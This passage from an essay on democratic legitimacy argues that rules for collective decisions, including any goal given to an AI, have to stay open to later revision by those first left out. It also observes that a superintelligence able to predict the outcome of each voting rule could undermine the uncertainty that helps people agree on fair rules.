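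The regress is therefore a serious problem when people choose a rule for one large decision and can foresee the result, but much less of one when they choose rules early, for many decisions, and can change them later. In practice the regress also stops somewhere, which in East Belgium is an elected parliament that voters can replace. Humanity has no such parliament, and the United Nations represents governments, some of which their own people cannot vote out.

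Landemore points out that many early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions. An imperfect group can start a legitimate process if the people it left out can later change both the answers and the rules. This defence would fail for a group that gave an AI a permanent goal, because the people it left out could never change that goal.

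Even if a process stays open, there is reason to settle its basic rules soon, while people are still uncertain which policies those rules will lead to. That uncertainty makes it easier to agree on fair rules. A superintelligence might remove it by predicting which policy each voting method, selection rule or signature threshold would eventually produce, so that anyone who could ask it would know which rules to support.
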